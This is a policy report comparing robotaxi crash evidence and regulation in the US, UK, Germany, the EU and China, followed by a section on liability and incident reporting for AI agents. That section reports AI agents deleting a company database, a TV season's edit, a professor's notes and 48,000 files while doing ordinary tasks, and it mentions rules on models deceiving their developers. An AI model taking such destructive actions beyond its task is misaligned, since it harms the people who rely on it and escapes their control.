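Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly 90 percent of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82 percent. It estimates the same percentage reduction in crashes that set off an air bag. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it estimates a 95 percent reduction, to about 3 from an expected 58.

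The comparison depends on the expected number of crashes, which Waymo calculates with some care. It starts with police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes.

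The last adjustment is the easiest to question, since it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82, and the number of avoided crashes would fall from 841 to a little over 500. Waymo has called the data "unequivocal", which is fair for the direction of the effect but too strong for a precise count of people spared injury.

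Waymo's researchers first published this kind of breakdown in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes from 56.7 million miles of driving into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

### Checks from outside the company

The best outside check comes from IIHS, a research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

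Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies then had to report almost every crash, however minor, while human drivers leave many unreported. The three researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent, and counted both answers as crashes. By that standard, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a rate 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent).

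The table compares these results with Waymo's own, although the categories match only roughly. A figure of 100% means Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo's injury crashes (expected of human drivers) | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate, by Waymo's analysis | Same share for police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections or at an angle | 15 (404) | 4% | 39% (26–59%) |
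| One vehicle hits another from behind | 88 (169) | 52% | 30% (19–47%) |
| Sideswipe | 12 (68) | 18% | 23% (12–45%) |
| Single vehicle | 2 (72) | 3% | 15% (6–40%) |
| Pedestrian | 7 (93) | 7% | 24% (3–169%) |
| Cyclist | 9 (65) | 14% | 119% (38–369%) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 (43) | 18% | 40% (6–281%) |

The alarming cyclist figure from IIHS rests on three crashes, and its interval includes both a large improvement and a large deterioration. Waymo's newer data cover five times as many miles and show a clear reduction. Rear-end crashes account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly, it seems, because other drivers run into its cars. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that IIHS counted, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

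The human benchmark for San Francisco varies widely depending on how it is calculated. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found about 1.3 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo gave more weight to the districts it serves, added unreported crashes, and calculated 6.7. Waymo's figure probably better reflects driving on the streets its cars use. But even compared with IIHS's figure, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower, though this is based on only five crashes.

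Insurance claims are a useful check on crash reports because the people who file them have a strong reason to report damage. Swiss Re's study with Waymo of 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. However, Waymo took part in the study, which counted only eleven claims against the company.

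None of this evidence is fully independent of Waymo. IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash accounts written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested how much a company's wording can influence a reader. An AI model classified crashes from the written accounts, and Jang compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. People may read more sceptically than the model, but IIHS's researchers worked from the same kind of text.

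Jang also avoided the mileage problem by examining what kinds of crashes automated cars have instead of how often they crash, and so could include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang found from the points of contact that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. This supports the claim that driverless cars rarely run into the car ahead, but it cannot establish that any company's cars crash less.

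### What the crash figures do not settle

Waymo's mileage is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the fleet has not necessarily passed RAND's test. Waymo publishes deaths and serious injuries as a single category, and RAND's death rate includes freeways and rural roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

IIHS found no deaths in the 50 million miles it studied. Human drivers on comparable streets would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time. The newer figure for serious injuries and deaths together is much stronger evidence. A fleet with so few serious injuries is unlikely to have a high death rate, but nobody has yet measured that rate well.

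The figures for individual cities rest on even less data. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have been expected to have about two. The comparison also cannot show how well Waymo's cars handle freeways, from which California barred them in November 2026. Analysts cautioned that the cars had driven only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

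Part of the fall in injuries comes from robotaxis often travelling empty, with nobody inside to hurt, rather than from better driving. About half of the Waymos in the driverless crashes IIHS studied had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes in federal records, Jang found that 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose from 28 to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

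Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, a crash rate 68 percent lower per mile is only 36 percent lower per passenger-carrying mile. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, so the fair comparison would be with another taxi service, but Waymo says nobody publishes the data for one.

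Some critics object to comparing automated vehicles with the average human driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026) called this standard "way too low". But Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

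The average driver is the right standard for deciding whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce injuries, but not for deciding whether Waymo has fixed what it reasonably could. An attentive, sober driver would be a more demanding standard, but there are no good figures for how many miles such people drive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its tests before release. It does not present its crash statistics as proof that the cars are safe enough.

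The results also do not apply to other fleets. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in IIHS's data, fewer than Waymo's 64, but IIHS could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage. Outsiders still cannot say whether Cruise, which California suspended in 2023, was more dangerous than Waymo, which the state allowed to continue.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla makes larger claims on weaker evidence. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The chart's figure implies 50 percent more crashes than the "10x" figure, because it leaves 15 percent of crashes rather than 10 percent.

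In May 2026, Reuters published Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy's investigation of the figures. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised its findings in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). According to the letter, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an air bag in its own cars, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many crashes leave a car needing a tow without setting off an air bag, so the mismatch made the human total larger regardless of how well the software drove. Available federal data on air bag crashes would have allowed a fairer comparison.

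Tesla also compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are much older on average and often lack features such as automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re results imply that drivers of the newest cars have roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so vehicle age alone could not create a tenfold advantage. It does add to the distortion from comparing mismatched crashes.

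Differences in road type can distort the comparison in the same way. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, with or without assistance. If 80 percent of assisted miles but only 20 percent of unassisted miles are on motorways, the overall rates are 1.6 crashes per million miles with assistance and 3.4 without. The assistance appears to prevent about half of all crashes, even though it has no effect. A credible comparison has to calculate crash rates separately for each type of road.

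The letter raises two further problems with how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla includes a crash only if the software was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over to avoid a hazard and crashed eight seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash. Tesla also relies on data that its cars send automatically, so it may miss severe crashes that destroy the equipment that sends the data.

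Reuters also interviewed former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars. They described cars that hit a concrete wall, drove into a construction zone or nearly struck children, and one worker said they would not ride in a Tesla robotaxi. These accounts show that serious failures happen, but not how often.

Tesla says Full Self-Driving greatly reduces crashes when a driver supervises it. The company warns that the software needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. It also acknowledges in its safety report that some events may be missing from the data because of a lost connection or damaged equipment. Tesla does not appear to have replied publicly to the senators.

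Because Level 2 cars need supervision, even a perfect version of Tesla's comparison couldn't show how safe the software is on its own. The cars' crash rate measures the software and the driver together. If drivers prevent most of the crashes that the software would cause, the rate will be low, but the car could still be dangerous without a driver. A better test of the software's contribution would compare similar Teslas on similar roads with and without the software.

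The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, the number of vehicles they have deployed and the method behind any public safety claim. A company can currently comply with every federal reporting rule and still advertise a safety figure that the regulator cannot check.

### Did launching early make Waymo safer?

Waymo's record does not show that launching before the rules were written made its cars safe. The company learned from driving on public roads, and RAND's calculation means that the strongest statistical evidence could come only from large-scale use. But Waymo also expanded slowly. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, where Waymo needed state permits at each stage, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

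If experience on the road were the main reason the cars crash less often than human drivers, their crash rate should have fallen as the miles accumulated. Teoh and colleagues found that it fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could be due to chance. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's test cars had a crash rate 64 percent below that of human drivers, close to the latest result. Backup drivers must have prevented some crashes in those cars, so the software may have improved since then. But the similar results make it harder to credit the driverless launch for the improvement over human drivers.

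Judging the policy by Waymo alone also leaves out the companies that failed. Uber and Cruise tested on public roads under the same federal policy, and both left the business, Uber after a pedestrian was killed and Cruise after one was badly hurt. Launching early gave all three companies the chance to learn, but it did not ensure that they learned fast enough.

Neither the inability of police to ticket Waymo's cars nor the lack of a required response time for remote assistants made the cars safer.

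### Does a good crash record excuse the problems left open?

Waymo's low crash rate is a strong reason to keep its cars in service while regulators deal with specific failures. Taking the whole fleet off city streets would probably cause more injuries, because many passengers would switch to cars that crash more often. Regulators can instead restrict a company only where it is failing, as California did on its freeways.

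But crash rates leave out many of those failures, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine without hitting anything. And someone injured by a robotaxi still needs to know who will pay, even if robotaxis prevent many other injuries.

Officials left it to Waymo to decide whether to publish its mileage, and outsiders could check the finding that its cars are safer only because it did. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. His researchers had to sort hundreds of crash reports by hand, and their study, published in July 2026, used data that ended in December 2024. Waymo drove more than 220 million miles between those dates, and the best independent study would not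 have detected it if the cars had become more dangerous in that time.

By default, each robotaxi company now decides whether to publish its mileage. Most publish little or nothing, and Waymo could stop publishing its mileage without breaking any federal rule.

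## Did countries that wrote rules first do better?

Britain and Germany passed laws on who is responsible for a driverless car before any company there offered the public driverless rides. Their laws cover several questions that American officials put off. But as of October 2026 nobody had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The laws have therefore hardly been tested in real traffic. China has large driverless fleets, but it did not write its national rules first.

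These countries offer the best available comparison with the American approach, but differences in results may have little to do with the rules. Their officials could study American experience, including the 2018 death in Tempe, before finishing their own rules. Their car industries, cities and traffic also differ from America's. In 2023 British roads had fewer than half as many deaths per mile as American roads, which leaves automated cars less room to improve safety.

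### What Britain's law requires

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to authorise a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. The benchmark is "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver with whom Waymo compares its cars. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles explaining how they will judge whether vehicles meet the benchmark.

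A named company with a good reputation and enough money must be responsible for keeping each authorised vehicle up to that standard. If the car runs a red light, ministers can fine the company or order it to change how its cars behave. They can also make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Most American states have no rule assigning that duty to anyone.

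The person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed, and it does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. It would not have protected George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road and so could not qualify as self-driving under the Act. British drivers who use Level 2 systems remain responsible for everything the car does.

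Under the Act's duty of candour, a company that gives ministers false or misleading safety information, or withholds information they have required, faces a fine, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened danger and that danger then kills or seriously injures someone. The person the company nominated to answer for the information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who went along with the offence. Showing that they took proper care is a defence for all of them except a manager who knowingly consented.

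Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a 2023 report that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In Britain, the basic offence might have applied to the managers responsible as well as to the company. The 14-year offence would not have applied, because Cruise withheld the information only after the pedestrian was injured.

### What Britain has put into force

Most of this has not yet taken effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives most of the dates below.

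| Part of the British rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer compensates the victim first | In force under a 2018 law, for vehicles the government recognises as self-driving |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on misleading marketing terms | Starts on 7 January 2027 |
| Statement of safety principles | Apparently still a draft; consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
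| Authorisation, named company, user immunity, duty of candour | Apparently not in force; planned for 2027 |

When the Act passed, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) said self-driving cars would probably be on British roads by 2026. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* now aims to implement the Act in 2027. Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that even the marketing offence had no effect for two years, because ministers had not specified the forbidden words. From January, companies may not use "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous driving" to sell British consumers a car that still needs a driver.

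The government opened a pilot scheme for driverless taxis and buses in May rather than wait for the full system. Britain is therefore also preparing to carry passengers before its rules are complete, partly to gather evidence for those rules. The government postponed the Act's civil penalties for breaking permit conditions, so the permit scheme began without them.

British cities can refuse consent for a taxi-like driverless service, a power San Francisco lacked in 2023. Such a service needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in its area, according to the government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly's committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself. It has heard familiar complaints about hesitant cars and poor communication with emergency services.

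No company seems to have used the new permits in London yet. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began selling rides there on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a responsible human at the wheel. At that point no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. The cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Tesla runs its Bay Area service on much the same legal basis.

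### Germany and the European system

Germany moved earlier and faster. In 2021 its parliament took about three months to pass a law that allows Level 4 vehicles into regular service. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres when it cannot proceed alone. German law already made a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries it causes, even if the victim cannot prove fault. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must also carry insurance that covers the supervisor too, store data on incidents, and give that data to the federal authority on request.

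Without knowing how well the software would eventually drive, Germany decided who may operate a driverless car, who supervises it and who pays for harm. This is good evidence that a legislature can decide early who is responsible, because who a car's keeper and insurer are does not depend on how its sensors are designed.

European countries approve vehicle types before sale, and one country's approval is normally valid across the EU. In 2022 the EU adopted its first common procedure for approving fully automated vehicles. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and safety evidence, and test the vehicle themselves. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents. As adopted, the regulation allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, fewer than the 2,500 an American exemption permits.

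On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. Governments have six months to object to the first version, so it could not take effect before late December.

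The second version took roughly ten years to finish, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and it still does not set a single measure of safe driving. FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

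### Tesla had to ask first

The effect of requiring approval before sale is clearest with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). American customers have had versions of the software since late 2020. In Europe, Tesla needed an authority's approval first, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, gave it in April 2026. That approval covered only the Netherlands, so a Dutch driver would presumably have to switch the system off at the border. RDW used an exception for technology that common European rules do not yet cover, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*.

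RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested the system, analysed driving data from Europe, collected its own data and is still monitoring the cars. NHTSA did none of this before Americans started using the software. According to Just Auto, the European and American versions run on different software, so they are not directly comparable. American crash reports and Tesla's American safety claims therefore cannot establish how well the Dutch cars will do.

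To get its driver-assistance software approved across the EU, Tesla needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Germany's transport minister supports approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), and Italy's backing in November brought the total to 12, by Prior's (2026) count. But two committee meetings passed without a vote (The News International, 2026, *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech*). Concerns about how the system handles speed were one obstacle (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*). The discussion was postponed again (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*), and the next meeting is on 15 December.

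While it waited, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to the *Q&A* (2026) of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. California needed more than three years and the threat of a sales ban to change Tesla's wording, whereas European governments got a larger change within months of the Dutch approval, before most of their citizens could buy the product. Regulators have much more leverage over a company that is still waiting for permission to sell its product.

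ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected to the process because an unelected committee, meeting in private, could allow hands-off driving in every European city based on one country's decision. Tesla also asked for the safety file behind the Dutch approval to stay sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). RDW has seen evidence that the American public never got, but the European public cannot check it either.

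Approval also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will find every fault. RDW says Ford's BlueCruise obtained European approval through the same exception, and the NTSB found serious weaknesses in how American BlueCruise cars monitor their drivers.

### China acted after a crash

In China, the national government controls which vehicles manufacturers may build and sell, and cities such as Beijing, Wuhan and Shenzhen issue permits for where robotaxis may run. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for harm it causes, and lets them recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Companies built large services under these local permits. In 2025 the technology company Baidu alone reported more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, most of them in China.

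Driver assistance spread even faster. By mid-2025 it was in 63 percent of new cars, according to Caixin Global's *China drafts rule to disable assisted driving systems for inattentive drivers* (2025), and no mandatory standard covered it. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance on a motorway. Xiaomi said the system detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow down, and that the car crashed seconds after the driver took control.

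The industry ministry was already working on the subject before the crash and had issued guidelines in February, according to The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025). But it moved faster afterward. In April it called in about 60 carmakers and set out limits on how they could advertise driver assistance systems, according to EVMagz. In September it published a draft standard that would require cars to monitor their drivers and disable the assistance for those who did not pay attention.

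The ministry announced the final standard on 2 July 2026, 15 months after the crash, and it becomes binding on 1 January 2027, six months later (Hunan Today, *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems*). A second Chinese standard, for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, follows on 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). In the United States, carmakers still decide how strictly to monitor drivers, more than ten years after Joshua Brown died using Autopilot.

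China therefore also deployed first and regulated later, but it regulated much sooner after the harm became obvious. Outsiders may never be able to tell whether the rules have made drivers there more attentive, because China does not appear to publish anything like NHTSA's monthly crash reports.

### How the records compare

| | United States | Britain | Germany and the EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
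| Problems with a binding answer | Crash reporting nationally; permits and traffic violations in some states | Passenger permits and who pays; most others await 2027 | Permission, remote supervision and who pays (Germany) | Local permits; driver monitoring from January 2027 |
| Driverless vehicles carrying the public | About 4,500 at Waymo alone | None known | None known | More than 1,000 |
| Known serious harm | A death in Tempe, a severe injury in San Francisco, and 14 deaths in the Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed | None from driverless services | None from driverless services | Three deaths in the Xiaomi crash; no full public count |
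| Time taken | Driving standard under consideration since 2013, with no draft yet | About nine years, from a legal review begun in 2018 to 2027 | Months for the German law; about ten years for the UN rules | 15 months from the Xiaomi crash to a driver-assistance standard |

Britain and Germany look best on the first measure, but their clean safety record means very little because they have had no driverless taxis that could crash. None of their answers counts as resolved yet, since that would require evidence of fewer failures for a given amount of driving.

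Their caution may also allow injuries that automated cars would prevent. Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes over 271 million miles is about three per million miles. If that rate held in Europe, a fleet that drove 20 million miles in a year would prevent about 60 injury crashes. The number would probably be lower in Britain, where human drivers crash less, and the London Assembly's committee doubts that American results will apply to London's streets at all.

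### Did the rules cause the delay?

European law clearly delayed Tesla's supervised system. Tesla had the product and wanted to sell it in Europe, but the law prevented this for more than five years. Europeans missed whatever benefits the software offers, but they also avoided sharing the road with its earlier versions, one of which Tesla had to recall in America.

The case that writing rules first helped is much weaker for robotaxis. Germany's law has been in force since 2021, and companies have still not launched a driverless service there. The cap of 1,500 vehicles and the cost of meeting the German conditions may have deterred some of them. But American developers also had good commercial reasons to start near home, in cities they had already mapped. California and the Chinese cities show that a government can require permission first and still end up with thousands of driverless cars.

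Britain's delay has more to do with how it wrote its law. The Act left the safety principles, the authorisation procedure and much else to later regulations. Companies could know in 2024 that a named entity would have to be responsible, but they could not yet become that entity, and they did not know when they could start or what they would have to prove.

### Were the early rules better informed?

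The German and British rules on responsibility, which set out who pays and who supervises, rest on choices that lawmakers could have made in 2016. Waiting may have improved the British duty of candour, since by 2024 Parliament had the example of Cruise, but lawmakers hardly needed that example to decide that a company should not mislead its regulator.

The countries that legislated early have mostly ended up with standards for how well a car must drive that are similar to America's. Britain's draft safety principles cover five themes, such as hazard anticipation and "obeying traffic rules", according to the government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. These are no more specific than the 28 competencies in the American policy of 2016. The UN rules rely on a safety case, as California's do. British ministers will at least have to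 say how well a car must drive before they authorise the first one, because the Act doesn't let them authorise any until Parliament has approved the principles.

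## What rules apply to AI agents already in use?

Britain and Germany decided who is responsible for a driverless car before the public could ride in one, but AI agents came into use without a similar decision. By December 2026 several laws applied to agents, but most bind only the few companies that train the most powerful models, and only for very serious harm. If an agent deletes a firm's files, the firm usually bears the loss and nobody has to report the incident.

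### What agents do and who is behind them

An agent is an AI model connected to software tools. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file or change a database. Other software carries out the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A person may approve every command, only the risky ones, or none.

Programmers use coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, which can edit a large program's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Security teams use Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. People also give agents office chores, such as renumbering the pages of a document.

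An agent can involve up to three parties. The developer trains the model. The builder turns it into a product and decides which tools it can use and when it must ask for approval. The operator connects the product to its own files and accounts. One company can have more than one of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, but different parties often hold them. The law treats the roles differently.

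### Three deletions

In April 2026 a Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as PocketOS and the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus. Cursor is another company's product that can run on Anthropic's models, although Mallett described it as operated by Anthropic. Anyone deciding whom to sue would need to make this distinction. PocketOS bore the loss first, and no AI law required PocketOS, Cursor's maker or Anthropic to report it.

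In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The backup also failed, so the production team has to edit the season again. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition. The producers bore the cost, at least at first. Probably no one had to report the deletion, even under European law.

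In the third and smallest case, a law professor asked a Claude agent to renumber pages, and it deleted the whole syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor lost the work, and no AI reporting rule covers that kind of loss.

Nobody can stop a nine-second deletion by watching the agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another alleged case, hardly easier to catch, in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The useful safeguards are set earlier, when the builder decides which commands need approval and the operator decides what the agent can access. No American law sets minimum requirements for either decision in ordinary business use.

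It is hard to tell how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. More importantly, nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period, so the count cannot be turned into a rate.

### Who pays

The vendor's contract is the first place to look. Software vendors usually disclaim most warranties and cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. A small firm that pays $200 a month under such a contract could recover at most $2,400, even if rebuilding its database cost $100,000. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap, but a startup or a professor normally accepts the standard terms.

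Negligence law gives limited protection to people who lose money or data because of an AI agent. In most American states, someone who has lost only money generally cannot recover it through a negligence claim, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The operator's customers face the same obstacle if they sue the builder or the developer, with whom they have no contract. They can usually claim only from the operator, which may be unable to recover the money from the builder or developer.

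An agent can also make mistaken purchases. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If a company's AI agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the company will normally owe the seller for all 500. Whether it can recover any of that money from the agent's builder again depends on its contract with the builder.

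California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. If a case like PocketOS's went to court in California, the builder could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that the customer had given the agent too much access.

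The defense that an AI system acted on its own would probably have been weak even without Assembly Bill 316. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The bill helps claimants in California by saving them from having to win that argument, but it does not settle the harder questions of proof and contract.

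The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers, covering software, including AI, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The builder of a defective agent can be liable, and so can the model's developer if the defect is in the model.

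However, only individuals can claim, and the directive covers destroyed data only if the data were not used for professional purposes. A person whose agent erases family photographs may have a claim, but PocketOS, the Swedish producers and the law professor would not, even if the new rules had applied when they lost their work.

The directive also mainly targets manufacturers, so it does little about an operator that sets up an agent carelessly. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove that an operator or someone else was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against operators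 therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

### Who has to report

The main reporting rules for AI are those for developers of very capable models and a European rule for high-risk systems, which has not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of the model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
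| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Broadly similar events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
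| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of those systems | The same kinds of harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 sets very high thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A wiped database falls far below that threshold, and none of the three deletions injured anyone. The deception trigger is the most relevant to an agent that has not yet hurt anyone, but it requires the model to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which an agent that misreads "renumber" does not do.

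The European threshold is lower because "serious harm to property" has no fixed dollar or euro figure. Someone could argue that destroying months of television editing qualifies. But the duty falls on the model's developer, which may never hear about the incident. The operator knows what happened, but this rule does not require it to tell the developer.

Data protection law covers part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, and the organisation responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to endanger anyone's rights. An agent that erased a clinic's patient records would probably trigger this duty, but one that erased the edit of a reality show probably would not, even though the contestants' faces are personal data. American state breach laws mostly deal with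 outsiders obtaining personal information, so they usually don't cover a simple deletion.

In the United States, neither the developer nor the company that built or runs an agent has to report an ordinary failure to a regulator. No AI law has an equivalent of NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The public learns of these failures when a victim or a journalist publishes them.

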